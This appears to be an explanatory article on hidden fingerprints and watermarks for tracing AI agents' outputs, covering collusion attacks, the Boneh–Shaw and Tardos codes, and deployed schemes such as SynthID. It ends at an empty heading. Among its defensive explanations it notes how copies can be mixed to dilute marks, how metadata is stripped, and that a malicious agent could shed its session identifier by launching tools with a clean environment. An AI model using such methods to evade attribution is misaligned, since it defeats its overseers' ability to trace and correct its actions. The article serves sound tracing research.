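# Hidden markers for tracing and gating AI agents when attackers compare marked copies

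## What the markers are for and how comparing copies threatens them

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that pursues a goal by taking actions such as reading files, sending messages or running code, with little human supervision. A developer typically runs one agent for many customers, and may later need to know which customer's agent wrote a certain text or took a certain action. One way to find out is to hide a slightly different marker in what each customer receives. But anyone who obtains several differently marked copies can compare them to see where they differ, then assemble a mixture that points to nobody or to the wrong person. Film distributors and pay-TV companies faced this problem long before AI agents existed.

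Suppose a company sells a thousand businesses access to an agent that writes market reports, and hides each customer's number in the wording of that customer's reports. If a report turns up on a public website, the company can read the number out of the text, find the account and close it. This works against a careless customer, but much less well against someone who opens three accounts under three business names, orders the same report through each, and publishes a blend of the three versions.

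Suppose a company marks each customer's copy with a ten-digit binary number, which is enough for a thousand customers, and an attacker holds accounts 5, 6 and 12. In binary, these are six zeros followed by 0101, 0110 and 1100. The three copies agree on the six zeros and on the digit worth four. The attacker can choose a 0 or a 1 for each of the other three digits, and so can produce any of eight numbers: 4, 5, 6, 7, 12, 13, 14 and 15. Five of these belong to innocent customers. If the attacker takes the majority digit at each place, the result is 4, and the company closes an innocent customer's account. This example assumes that the attacker leaves alone the digits on which all three copies agree, because comparison does not reveal them. Researchers call this the marking assumption.

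A *context* is the account, licensed copy, session or environment in which an agent runs and which a marker should identify. Each of the thousand accounts is one context. A *marked copy* is anything that carries one context's marker, whether a text, a record of actions, a key, a program or a set of weights (the learned numbers that make up a model). A *tracing marker*, such as the number in the reports, lets someone learn afterwards which context a thing came from. The presence of a *gating marker* changes what an agent or program does, as when a secret phrase unlocks a capability. A *fingerprint* is a marker that a developer inserts on purpose and that differs from copy to copy. The term excludes behavioural traits, which are a model's natural habits, such as a favourite turn of phrase.

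Holders who pool their marked copies form a *coalition*. Its size is c, and the total number of copies is n; here c is 3 and n is 1,000. The company makes a *false accusation* if it names a copy whose holder took no part, and a *missed accusation* if it names no member of the coalition. Naming a single member counts as success. Cohen, Hoover and Schoenbach (2024) explain in *Watermarking Language Models for Many Adaptive Users* that nobody can promise more in general, because the coalition can always leak one member's copy unedited, and nothing in that copy points to the others.

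The coalition size c is the number of copies, even if one person holds them all. A consultant who runs the agent for eight clients, each with its own account, counts as a coalition of eight. So does an agent that works in eight environments and remembers what it received in each. Finer marking makes such coalitions easier to form. In *IDs for AI Systems*, Chan, Kolt and colleagues (2024) propose an identity for each "instance" of an AI system, which is roughly one chat session. Under their definition, regenerating a response creates a new instance. If a developer put a different marker in every instance, an ordinary user could get three marked versions of one answer by regenerating it twice.

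AI safety researchers also use "collusion" for a different problem, in which AI agents conspire with each other, for example to hide something from the people who supervise them. In the marking problem, the colluders are whoever holds the copies, and the agents that produced those copies may not be involved. An overseer worried about conspiring agents would want to read or block their messages, whereas a tracing code has to identify a member of the coalition even when its members communicate freely.

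### From film copies to agents

In the textbook case, which Cohen and colleagues retell, a distributor sends a film to several reviewers before its release. Each copy carries its own *codeword*, a string of symbols with one symbol hidden in each scene. Reviewers who want to leak the film without being identified can combine scenes from different copies. Similarly, each pay-television subscriber's decoder holds its own set of keys, and subscribers can pool their keys to build a pirate decoder.

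| Setting | The marked copy | Who holds it | What a coalition compares or combines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film before release | The film, with one symbol per scene | A reviewer | The same scene in several copies |
| Pay television | The keys in a decoder | A subscriber | Keys from several decoders |
| Agent's text | Reports and messages from one account | A customer | Answers to the same request |
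| Agent's actions | A record of choices in one session or environment | Whoever can see the record | Choices made in the same task |
| Model weights | One licensed copy of the model | A licensee | The weights, number by number |
| Gated agent or program | A key, or a program that contains one | A user or licensee | Keys, or programs and their behaviour |

The film analogy fits weights better than it fits text and actions. Two prints of a film, or two licensed copies of the same model, match everywhere except at the marks, so every difference the coalition finds is a mark. Two runs of an agent on the same request differ even without marks, because a language model samples its words partly at random, so comparing them reveals less. But attackers can still easily dilute the marks by mixing outputs, even if they can't see them. Cohen and colleagues imagine three ChatGPT users who write a shoddy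 legal brief together, each borrowing from their own model's output, editing it and adding passages of their own.

### When an open identifier is enough

Developers often don't need to hide a marker, because coding agents already identify themselves. Steele (2026), in *Agent attribution via Trusted Identity Propagation*, notes that Claude Code, Codex and Amp each put a session or thread number in environment variables, the settings a program passes to the tools it starts. Steele built a demonstration that copies this number into a signed credential, so that Amazon's cloud log shows the agent and session alongside the request. If storage is deleted, an engineer can then look up which session deleted it.

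Such identifiers vary widely in how precisely they identify an agent. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) classes a hash of the model, a short digital digest, as a partial identifier because it groups agents of the same release and cannot separate one instance from another. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) counts API keys and OAuth tokens, which let a program use an online service, among the existing aids for tracing an incident, and warns that an internet address may not reliably identify an agent instance. Chan and colleagues object that such tokens usually belong to a user or a device and do not identify anyone across different services, which is part of their case for giving each instance its own ID. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) had already proposed unique identifiers that link an action to an agent and to its user, developer and deployer.

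Signatures help against false or misplaced identifiers. Chan and colleagues consider attackers who alter an ID in transit, forge an ID in somebody else's name, or attach a genuine ID to the wrong instance, and they point to existing tools for each attack (encrypted connections, digital signatures, standards that bind a claim to a piece of content). In a leak, however, the identifier is usually missing. A signature proves that an identifier is genuine only while it stays attached, and whoever holds the text can delete the identifier. Gowal, Bunel and colleagues (2025), in *SynthID-Image*, observe that metadata often disappears by accident and is trivial to remove on purpose.

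A gatekeeper can make up for this. Chan and colleagues suggest that businesses offering financial transactions to AI systems could limit how many requests they accept from systems that show no ID, which would give the agent a reason to keep its ID on. But no gatekeeper checks a market report pasted into a web forum. Open identifiers are therefore enough when the agent and its holder cooperate or when a service along the way requires them, but not when the holder wants to remove the link and controls the only copy that carries it.

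Official work on agent identity has started with the cooperative case. In *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) describe a possible project of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that would apply existing login and authorization standards to agents inside enterprises, where an organisation has more control over both the agents and the systems they reach. The project's initial scope excludes external agents from untrusted sources. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew over 600 formal responses. Steele also acknowledges that a particularly malicious agent could escape detection in the cloud demonstration by starting its tools with a clean environment.

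### What a watermark can carry

A hidden marker inside text or an image is usually called a watermark. A *zero-bit* watermark lets a detector determine only whether the content is marked. A *multi-bit* watermark also carries a message, such as a user number. Cohen and colleagues illustrate the difference with a scammer who uses ChatGPT to run a romance scam. A messaging platform that detects a zero-bit mark can ban the bot, but the scammer then moves to another platform. If a multi-bit mark identified the scammer's account, the provider could cut off the scammer's access to ChatGPT or go to court.

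A developer might try to get the same result by giving each user a separate zero-bit key, but whoever checks a text would then have to try every key. Cohen and colleagues cite a figure of more than 180 million monthly ChatGPT users. A user number is far more compact, since 28 binary digits are enough for 180 million users and ten are enough for a thousand. Against a coalition the message has to be longer, because bare numbers fail as they did in the example of customers 5, 6 and 12.

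Cohen and colleagues name four properties that a useful watermark needs. *Soundness* means that text from other sources almost never sets off the detector. *Completeness* means that the marked model's unedited output sets off the detector. *Robustness* means that the mark survives editing, such as deleting or rearranging phrases. *Undetectability* means that no efficient observer without the secret key can tell marked output from unmarked output, even after collecting many outputs and running any feasible statistical test on them. Tracing requires a stricter form of soundness, in which the mark must not point to an innocent customer even when a coalition tries hard to frame one.

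### What is in use in 2026

SynthID-Text, developed at Google DeepMind, watermarks the text of Google's Gemini models. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the mechanism. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, drawing it at random from candidates with different probabilities. SynthID-Text changes how the draw happens:

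1. A secret key and the last few tokens (four in the experiments) determine a random seed.
2. The seed gives every possible next token a score of 0 or 1 in each of several rounds.
3. The system draws candidates from the model's own probabilities, eight of them if there are three rounds, and pairs them off. The higher score wins each match, with ties broken at random.
4. The last candidate left becomes the next token.

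Anyone with the key can recompute the scores for a text and average them. The average should be about one half for unmarked text and somewhat higher for marked text. This check does not require the model, and it is more reliable for longer texts.

Google tested the scheme on live traffic, analysing about 20 million marked and unmarked Gemini responses. The share of thumbs-up ratings differed by 0.01% and that of thumbs-down ratings by 0.02%, and neither difference was statistically significant. The standard configuration guarantees that, averaged over the random seeds, a single marked response has the same distribution as an unmarked one. Dathathri and colleagues acknowledge some loss of variety between responses, so this guarantee is weaker than cryptographic undetectability.

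On August 14, 2026, Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of the same method to comply with the EU's AI Act. According to Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026), the watermark cannot mark text where only one word will do, and code generally carries less of it than prose. This matters for agents because much of their output is code and exact commands. By December, the mark covered many models, including older ones, and applied to the API and the coding agent Claude Code as well as the chat product, according to Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content*. Detection was still in private preview, open to eligible groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers.

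Neither company presents its text watermark as a way to identify users. Anthropic says that nothing in its watermark or key would let anyone recover the user, the organisation or the chat. *Google SynthID* describes a tool for finding out whether Google's AI made or altered something, and doesn't address whether a mark could identify a person. Dathathri and colleagues describe a detector that decides whether a text came from the watermarked model. As their makers describe them, both marks are zero-bit. In the case of the leaked market report, they could show that a Claude or Gemini model was probably involved, but all thousand customers would remain equally suspect.

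Outsiders cannot easily check even that much for Gemini. In *Does Gemini API text output carry SynthID watermarking?*, a 2026 thread on Google's developer forum, one person replied that text from the API carries no watermark, then later corrected this to say that it does. Another reply confirmed that there is no public tool for detecting the watermark in such text.

A company has good reasons to leave user numbers out. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, worries that identifiers that let services connect an agent's activities across contexts could expose a person's medical condition or job search. A hidden identifier carries the same risk, and the person cannot see that the identifier is there.

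Google's image watermark comes closer to tracing. Gowal and colleagues report that the version offered to partners holds a 136-bit message in a 512 by 512 pixel image, and that when outside companies use the watermarking service, the message has to distinguish one customer from another. They also discuss a collusion attack, in which someone generates the same image again and looks for differences between the marks. They propose making the process repeatable, so that the same model, prompt and seed always give the same marked image. This prevents the comparison within one account. Two customers with different messages still receive different marks by design, so if they put the same picture through the service, they can compare their copies as the film reviewers could.

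### What a proof promises

Gowal and colleagues regard perfect security as impossible, and tried to make the key attacks as difficult and expensive as they could. They tested their system against attacks that they and others had thought of. A *provable guarantee* covers every attack of a certain kind, including attacks nobody has invented yet, but only under certain conditions. It requires a model of what the attacker wants, knows and can do, as well as assumptions about the marks and the underlying mathematics. It also includes an error bound, which is a ceiling on the probability of a false or missed accusation. For the agent service, a guarantee might be that if any three customers pool their reports and mix them in any way, the chance of accusing an innocent customer is below one in a million, provided that the three cannot change the hidden symbols that match across their copies.

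Cohen and colleagues' multi-user watermark for language models is one example. Their attacker is any efficient algorithm that controls up to c accounts and can choose each prompt based on earlier answers. They assume a zero-bit watermark that is already undetectable, sound and robust against such prompting, and they promise to trace a leak only if it stays close to enough of the model's output. Their error probability is "negligible", which means that as a security setting λ grows, the error eventually falls below 1/λ, 1/λ² and every higher power of 1/λ. This describes only how fast the error shrinks, so a developer still has to choose λ and calculate the actual probability.

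That number has to hold for all customers together. Dathathri and colleagues report detection rates at a false-positive rate of 1%, which is reasonable for testing whether a model wrote a given text. But a company that ran a separate test with that error rate on each of its thousand customers would accuse about ten innocent ones after every leak. The limit on c is just as strict. A guarantee for coalitions of three no longer holds once the attacker opens a fourth account, and the company may have no way of knowing this.

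## What colluders can and cannot change

Hundreds of years ago, publishers of logarithm tables put small random errors into insignificant decimals, different in each copy, so that the authorities could trace an illegally sold copy to its owner. A group of owners could compare their copies and correct errors that appeared in only some of them, but could not remove an error that all their copies shared (Huang and Moulin, 2010, *On the Saddle-point Solution and the Large-Coalition Asymptotics of Fingerprinting Games*). Boneh and Shaw built a mathematical model on this limit, which they first presented at the Crypto conference in 1995 and which researchers still use (Boneh and Shaw, 1998, *Collusion secure fingerprinting for digital data*).

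### The marking assumption

In the model, a company hides one symbol at each of L positions in every copy of a product. The positions are the same in all copies and unknown to the customers. The L symbols in a copy form its codeword, and the n codewords together form the *code*. Most of the theory uses only the symbols 0 and 1.

Suppose a coalition holds the codewords x¹, x², …, xᶜ. A position is *undetectable* to the coalition if all of these codewords have the same symbol there, and *detectable* if at least two of them differ. Under the marking assumption, the word y in the coalition's pirate copy must keep the shared symbol at every undetectable position. A word that meets this condition is feasible, and for binary codes the *feasible set* is:

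F(x¹, …, xᶜ) = { y ∈ {0,1}ᴸ : at every position i, yᵢ equals xʲᵢ for at least one member j }

Suppose a coalition holds two copies, each with six hidden positions. Copy A carries 011010 and copy B carries 001110. They differ in positions 2 and 4, so every feasible word has the form 0?1?10. The coalition can put a 0 or a 1 in each gap, which gives four words, the two original codewords and two new ones, 001010 and 011110. If the company gave 011110 to an innocent customer, the coalition can frame that customer. If nobody received 001010, a leak with that word matches no customer.

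Longer codewords give the coalition far more choice. Two random codewords of 100 positions differ in about 50, which leaves about 2⁵⁰ feasible words, or a thousand trillion. But the two codewords also agree in about 50 positions, and an innocent customer's random codeword has only about one chance in 2⁵⁰ of matching the leak at all of those. These shared positions become scarce as the coalition grows. If the company chose every symbol by tossing a fair coin, two members would agree in half of the positions, three in a quarter, and ten in only one out of 512. Codes for larger coalitions therefore include many positions where one symbol is much more common than the other.

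The reasons for believing the marking assumption depend on the product. In software, the hidden symbols sit among digits that the program needs. Anthapadmanabhan, Barg and Dumer explain in *On the Fingerprinting Capacity Under the Marking Assumption* that a coalition can safely change any position where its copies differ, because that position must be a mark, but a change anywhere else may damage the program. For films, Furon and Pérez-Freire (2009) explain in *Worst case attacks against binary probabilistic traitor tracing codes* that the company uses a secret key to hide each symbol in a few seconds of picture or sound. Without the key, pirates cannot make a scene that carries a symbol missing from all their copies, so they have to choose among the versions they hold. Neither reason applies if a coalition paraphrases an entire text.

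With three or more symbols, versions of the model also differ in what the coalition can write at a detectable position. The *narrow-sense* version allows only symbols that appear there in the coalition's own copies, while the *wide-sense* version allows any symbol in the alphabet. Suppose a company marks a report by choosing between "big", "large" and "huge" in one sentence. Two customers who received "big" and "large" could easily think of "huge", so the narrow-sense version would underestimate what they can do. Some versions also let the coalition make a detectable symbol unreadable.

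*Digital Fingerprinting Codes* (Barg, Blakley and Kabatiansky, 2003) shows that none of this makes a difference for binary codes. A coalition that sees both a 0 and a 1 at a position already has every symbol in the alphabet. If it erases the symbol there, the tracer can fill in a 0 and treat the result as a word the coalition could have produced.

### Protecting innocent customers

A code is *frameproof* against coalitions of size c if no such coalition can produce the codeword of a customer outside it. *Bounds and Algorithms for Frameproof Codes and Related Combinatorial Structures* (Dalai, Della Fiore and colleagues, 2023) defines this to mean that, for any customer and any c others, there is at least one position where the customer's symbol differs from all of theirs. The innocent customer with 011110 has no such position against A and B, because A has the same 1 in position 2, B has the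 same 1 in position 4, and all three agree everywhere else.

A company with a thousand customers can make a frameproof code with a thousand positions by giving each customer a 1 in a different position and 0s everywhere else. A coalition without customer 17 has only 0s in position 17 and cannot write a 1 there, so even the other 999 customers together cannot frame customer 17.

Much shorter codes are enough against small coalitions. Dalai and colleagues found an efficient randomized way to build binary frameproof codes of length on the order of c² log n, which is within a factor of about log c of the shortest possible. For a million customers and coalitions of three, their formula gives a length of roughly 1,100 positions. *Quantitative frameproof codes and hypergraphs* (Zhong, Huang and Zhang, 2025) extends the theory to weaker coalitions, which can write a symbol only if it appears in at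 least s of their copies.

But the thousand-position code is useless for tracing colluders. Each customer's copy has a single 1, in a different position from everyone else's, so any two copies differ in exactly two positions. If two customers write 0 in both, the leaked copy contains only 0s. Any other pair could have made the same copy, so although no innocent customer is implicated, the guilty pair can't be identified.

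*Secure frameproof codes* prevent this trick. *Improved Constructions of Frameproof Codes* (2012) defines them as codes in which no coalition of up to c customers can frame a separate coalition of up to c customers, so two pairs with no member in common can never produce the same word. These codes are still not enough for tracing, because pairs that share a member can produce the same word.

### Why tracing cannot be free of error

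Suppose a third customer, D, holds 110100, and nobody holds 011110. The last row of this table shows the majority symbol at each position.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Majority | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Any two of customers A, B and D can produce 011110. Where the two agree, their shared symbol is the majority symbol, and where they differ, they can write either one. So whichever customer the company accuses, the other two could have made the copy without that customer's help.

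The same argument works for any three binary codewords of any length. Peikert, shelat and Smith recount in *Lower Bounds for Collusion-Secure Fingerprinting* how Boneh and Shaw used the majority word to show that no tracing method can be correct unconditionally.

The error is also large if the coalition knows all three codewords. A tracer could choose at random which of the three customers to accuse, but the probabilities of accusing each one add up to at most 1, so at least one pair has a combined probability of two thirds or less. If that pair made the copy, the tracer fails at least a third of the time, however long the codewords are.

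The company can therefore publish its general method, but it must pick the actual code at random from a large family and keep that choice secret. Anthapadmanabhan and colleagues compare this to encryption, where everyone may know the method and only the key is secret. A and B then cannot see D's codeword, so they cannot work out the majority word. They might still guess it. If they toss a coin at each of the two positions where they differ, they get 011110 one time in four. With 50 such positions, the chance is one in 2⁵⁰.

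Guarantees for binary codes are therefore always probabilistic. Barg and colleagues also proved that for the error to fall exponentially with code length, the number of possible keys must grow exponentially too.

The majority argument can fail with larger alphabets, because three customers may hold three different symbols at a position, leaving no majority. Barg and colleagues cite codes that trace without error and serve a number of customers that grows exponentially with the code's length, if the alphabet has more symbols than the coalition has members. These codes work only in the narrow-sense version. No useful zero-error code exists if the coalition can write a symbol it never received or erase one.

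### The Boneh–Shaw code

Boneh and Shaw's own solution starts from a small code in which the customers' codewords form a staircase. This is the version for five customers:

| Customer | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 | Block 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Each block consists of d positions, and a customer has the same symbol in all of them. The company then shuffles all the positions into a secret order, the same for every customer, so that the customers cannot see which positions belong to which block. When a pirate copy turns up, the company undoes the shuffle and counts the 1s in each block:

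1. Only customer 1 has 1s in block 1. If the pirate copy has any 1 there, customer 1 is guilty.
2. Only customer 5 has 0s in block 4. If the pirate copy has any 0 there, customer 5 is guilty.
3. Otherwise, the share of 1s is zero in block 1 and 100% in block 4, so it must rise by at least a third between some two neighbouring blocks.
4. The company accuses the one customer whose symbol changes between those two blocks.

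Suppose the share of 1s in the pirate copy rises sharply between blocks 2 and 3. The two blocks differ only in customer 3's copy, so a coalition without customer 3 sees the same pattern in both and, after the shuffle, cannot treat them differently. Its pirate copy would have about the same share of 1s in each block, apart from chance. A large difference is therefore strong evidence that customer 3 took part.

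This also explains the length of the code. With c blocks, the company can count on a rise of only about 1/c. To tell that rise from chance, it needs about c² positions in each block, just as a pollster has to quadruple the sample to halve the margin of error. According to Peikert and colleagues, Boneh and Shaw proved that d ≥ 2c² log(2c/ε) is enough for c + 1 customers, where ε is the allowed error probability. For five customers and an error of one in a thousand, this gives 288 positions per block if the logarithm is natural, so the company would have to hide 1,152 symbols across the four blocks.

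The number of blocks also grows with the number of customers, so a single staircase for a thousand customers would be very long. Boneh and Shaw therefore added a second layer by dividing the product into many segments and putting a short staircase, with about 2c steps, in each. Every customer gets a randomly chosen step in each segment. For each segment of a pirate copy, the tracer works out a step that at least one colluder held. The tracer then accuses the customer whose steps match these most often.

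This works because every segment matches at least one of the c colluders, so at least one colluder matches in at least 1/c of the segments. An innocent customer matches by luck in only about 1/(2c) of them. To separate these two rates reliably for all n customers, the company needs on the order of c log n segments. Each segment takes about c³ positions, so the total length is on the order of c⁴ log n, times a factor that depends on the permitted error.

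The length grows slowly with the number of customers, since going from a thousand to a million only doubles log n. But doubling the size of the coalition multiplies the length by 16. Peikert and colleagues considered such lengths impractical on the internet, where file-sharing services could bring a hundred or more copies together. They also proved that the staircase itself cannot be made asymptotically shorter. In their attack, the coalition writes 1s with a probability that rises smoothly with the number of members who hold a 1, so no single step stands out. A much shorter code needed a different design, and in 2003 Gábor Tardos published one whose length grows with c² instead of c⁴.

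### How a coalition mixes its copies

The marking assumption limits what a coalition can write, but the coalition can use any rule at the detectable positions. *Capacities and Capacity-Achieving Decoders for Various Fingerprinting Games* (Laarhoven, 2014) lists five common strategies. The last two columns of the table show how likely a coalition of three is to write a 1.

| Strategy | What the coalition writes | If one member has a 1 | If two members have a 1 |
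|---|---|---|---|
| Interleaving | The symbol of a randomly chosen member | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| Majority | The more common symbol | 0 | 1 |
| Minority | The less common symbol | 1 | 0 |
| Coin flip | 0 or 1 with equal probability | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| All-ones | 1 whenever any member has one | 1 | 1 |

More generally, a strategy is a list of probabilities θ₀, θ₁, …, θ_c, where θ_z is the chance of writing a 1 when z members have a 1. The marking assumption requires θ₀ = 0 and θ_c = 1. The coalition can choose the other c − 1 probabilities freely, so the five strategies are examples from an infinite range.

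Some strategies require more knowledge than others. Furon and Pérez-Freire point out that interleaving requires no comparison, because colluders can agree who will supply which part before they receive their copies. For majority, minority and coin flip, they have to sort the versions of each part into identical groups, but they don't need to know which version stands for 1. For all-ones, they also need to know which version stands for 1, and film pirates might not. Two pirates who cannot tell 0 from 1 effectively have only one strategy, because interleaving and coin flip are the same for them.

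A tracing method designed for one strategy can fail completely against another. Suppose the company assumes that coalitions always use all-ones. Under that strategy, A and B would produce 011110, and no colluder would ever have a 1 where the pirate copy has a 0, so the company could safely clear any customer who did. But if A and B write 0s instead, the pirate copy is 001010. A has a 1 in position 2 and B has a 1 in position 4, where the pirate copy has 0s, so the company clears both guilty customers.

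The company has to fix its code before it sends out any copies, whereas the coalition can study the published method and then pick whichever strategy works best against it. A guarantee therefore has to hold in the worst case. For a chosen error limit ε, a code is collusion-secure if, for every coalition of at most c members and every strategy that obeys the marking assumption:

Pr[the tracer names no member of the coalition, or names anyone outside it] ≤ ε

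The probability covers the company's secret choice of code and any random choices by the coalition. Furon and Pérez-Freire found that testing only against majority and minority votes can greatly overestimate a code's strength, because both are far from the worst attack. A guarantee that holds against any strategy requires a longer code. According to Laarhoven, a length proportional to c is enough if the tracer knows in advance that the coalition will use all-ones, compared with c² when the strategy is unknown.

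Huang and Moulin point out that the tracer must also be able to accuse no one, because a coalition larger than c may leave too little evidence to support an accusation.

Even within the limit, the tracer is guaranteed to name only one member, since A and B could publish 011010 unchanged. A member who supplies only a few symbols is almost as hard to find as one who supplies none. The tracer can often name more members when every member contributes. For coalitions of two, Barg and colleagues constructed codes that let the tracer either name both members, with a small probability of error, or name one of them with certainty.

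## How Tardos's code names a colluder

Boneh and Shaw's staircase is a fixed pattern whose positions the company shuffles. Tardos (2003), in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes*, dropped the pattern and drew every symbol at random. His tracer instead scores each customer by how well their codeword matches the pirate copy, giving rare matches more weight, and accuses everyone whose score passes a threshold.

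### Drawing the code

Suppose the company that sells market reports wants to trace any coalition of up to ten among its thousand customers, with at most a one-in-a-million chance of accusing anybody innocent. That makes c = 10, n = 1,000 and ε = 0.000001. Blayer and Tassa, in *Improved Versions of Tardos’ Fingerprinting Scheme*, set out the construction with Tardos's original constants. The company proceeds as follows:

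1. It sets the length of the codewords to L = 100c² ln(n/ε), rounding the natural logarithm up to a whole number. Here the logarithm is 20.7, which rounds up to 21, so L is 210,000.
2. For each position i, it draws a secret number pᵢ between 0 and 1, the *bias*. It picks an angle r at random between t′ and 90° − t′ and takes pᵢ = sin² r. The small angle t′ satisfies sin² t′ = 1/(300c). It is about 1° here, which keeps every bias between 1/3,000 and 2,999/3,000.
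3. It gives each customer a 1 at position i with probability pᵢ and a 0 otherwise, making a separate random draw for every customer and every position.
4. It hides the codewords in the customers' copies and keeps both the biases and the codewords secret.

A typical video system can reliably recover about seven hidden binary symbols per minute, according to *Tardos fingerprinting is better than we thought* by Škorić, Vladimirova and colleagues. At that rate, a code of 210,000 symbols would fill 500 hours of film.

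Squaring the sine of a random angle produces many biases near 0 and 1 and few in between. With t′ in radians, the density of the biases is

f(p) = 1 / ((π − 4t′) √(p(1 − p))).

With no cutoff (t′ = 0), the biases follow the *arcsine distribution*. About 41% of them lie below 0.1 or above 0.9, and only 13% lie between 0.4 and 0.6.

The density determines how much a coalition sees. At a position with bias p, all c copies carry a 1 with probability pᶜ and a 0 with probability (1 − p)ᶜ. Averaged over the arcsine distribution, each of these probabilities comes to C(2c,c)/4ᶜ, where C(2c,c) is the number of ways to choose c things out of 2c. The copies therefore differ in a share 1 − 2·C(2c,c)/4ᶜ of the positions:

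| Copies compared | Positions that differ, arcsine biases | Positions that differ, fair coin tosses |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 25% | 50% |
| 3 | 37.5% | 75% |
| 10 | 65% | 99.8% |
| 25 | 78% | nearly 100% |

The cutoff raises the arcsine figures slightly. In the company's code, ten colluders would still have about 70,000 positions where all their copies agree, compared with about 400 if the code used fair coin tosses.

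### Scoring the customers

When a pirate copy turns up, the tracer reads the word hidden in it and goes through the positions where that word has a 1. At each of them, a customer's score changes by

- +√((1 − p)/p) if the customer also has a 1, or
- −√(p/(1 − p)) if the customer has a 0.

Tardos's original method ignores the positions where the pirate copy has a 0. The tracer accuses everyone whose total exceeds the threshold T = 20c ln(n/ε), again with the logarithm rounded up. For the company, T is 4,200.

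In this example, the code has five positions with biases 0.1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9. Customers A and B collude, while D is innocent. A and B's copies differ at positions 1 and 4, where they choose to write a 1 and a 0 respectively.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | |
| A's codeword | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| B's codeword | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
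| D's codeword | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |
| Pirate copy | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | |
| A's score | +3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1/3 | 4.33 |
| B's score | −1/3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1/3 | 1 |
| D's score | −1/3 | 0 | +1 | 0 | +1/3 | 1 |

A's match in position 1 counts for 3 points because only one customer in ten has a 1 there. The match in position 5 counts for a third of a point because nine in ten have the same bit there.

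These scores don't prove who colluded. B is as guilty as A but ties with D. A has the highest score, but anyone with 1s in positions 1, 3 and 5 gets the same total, and an innocent customer has that combination with probability 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.9, or 4.5%. Among the company's thousand customers, about 45 innocent ones would tie with A. The code needs many thousands of positions to separate the colluders' scores from scores that innocent customers get by luck.

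### Why innocent customers stay near zero

An innocent customer has a 1 with probability p and a 0 with probability 1 − p, so the average change at a scored position is

p·√((1 − p)/p) − (1 − p)·√(p/(1 − p)) = √(p(1 − p)) − √(p(1 − p)) = 0.

At position 1, for example, D had one chance in ten of gaining 3 points and nine chances in ten of losing a third of a point. The coalition decides which positions count by choosing where to write a 1, but it chooses without knowing D's symbols, so D's expected gain is zero at every position it picks.

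The same kind of calculation gives a variance of exactly 1 at each scored position. Even if the pirate copy were all 1s, the standard deviation of D's total over 210,000 positions would be √210,000, or about 458, and the threshold of 4,200 is more than nine times that.

Without assuming that the scores follow a bell curve, Tardos's proof bounds the average of e^(αS), where S is an innocent customer's total score and α is 1/(10c). By this bound, the chance that S exceeds T is at most e^(α²L − αT). If k is the rounded logarithm, then α²L is k and αT is 2k, so the chance is at most e^(−k), which is no more than ε/n. At most n customers are innocent, so the chance of accusing any of them is at most ε.

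The cutoff protects innocent customers from high scores caused by chance. With biases no lower than 1/3,000, a single match adds at most 55 points. At a position with a bias of 1/100,000,000, a match would add 10,000 points, which would be enough for an accusation on its own.

This argument doesn't depend on the number of colluders, so the limit on false accusations holds for coalitions of any size, including those larger than c. Blayer and Tassa's version of the theorem makes this explicit. If the company prepares for ten colluders and faces forty, it may fail to name any of them, but the risk to everyone else stays below one in a million.

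### Why the colluders' total must grow

Suppose z of the c colluders have a 1 at some position and the coalition writes a 1 there. Together, their scores change by

(z − cp) / √(p(1 − p)).

This sum is positive if the colluders have more 1s than the bias would predict and negative if they have fewer. Writing a 0 changes nothing. So the colluders want to write a 1 only where the sum is negative, but they can see z and not p.

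Tardos's density makes z useless as a guide. A particular arrangement of z ones and c − z zeros occurs with probability pᶻ(1 − p)ᶜ⁻ᶻ. Multiplying this by the sum above and by the arcsine density 1/(π√(p(1 − p))) gives 1/π times the derivative of pᶻ(1 − p)ᶜ⁻ᶻ. To average over the biases, we integrate this product from p = 0 to p = 1, which gives 1/π times the value of pᶻ(1 − p)ᶜ⁻ᶻ at p = 1 minus its value at p = 0.

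If the colluders' copies differ, that expression is 0 at both ends. So writing either a 1 or a 0 at a detectable position doesn't change the coalition's total on average.

If all the colluders have a 1, the expression is pᶜ, which rises from 0 to 1 as p goes from 0 to 1. Under the marking assumption, they must leave that 1 in place. These positions raise the coalition's total by an average of 1/π, or about 0.32, for every position in the code. All the growth comes from symbols that the colluders share and cannot detect, so the argument fails if they can erase or rewrite those symbols too.

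Over 210,000 positions, ten colluders' combined score should reach about 67,000 points. If it exceeds 42,000, at least one of the ten must have more than 4,200 points, and the tracer names that customer. To allow for bad luck and the cutoff, Tardos's proof uses a growth rate of only 0.25 points per position, which still gives a total of 52,500.

The colluders' expected total score is almost the same however many of them there are, so the average score per member falls as the coalition grows. If the company's coalition has more than about 16 members, they can split the total evenly and each expect to stay below the threshold.

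Škorić and colleagues use the same comparison to explain why the length has to grow with c². An innocent customer's score typically differs from zero by about √L, while a colluder's average share of the total is about L/(πc). Doubling the coalition halves each share, so the company needs four times as many positions for colluders to stand out as clearly as before.

### Why the biases must stay secret

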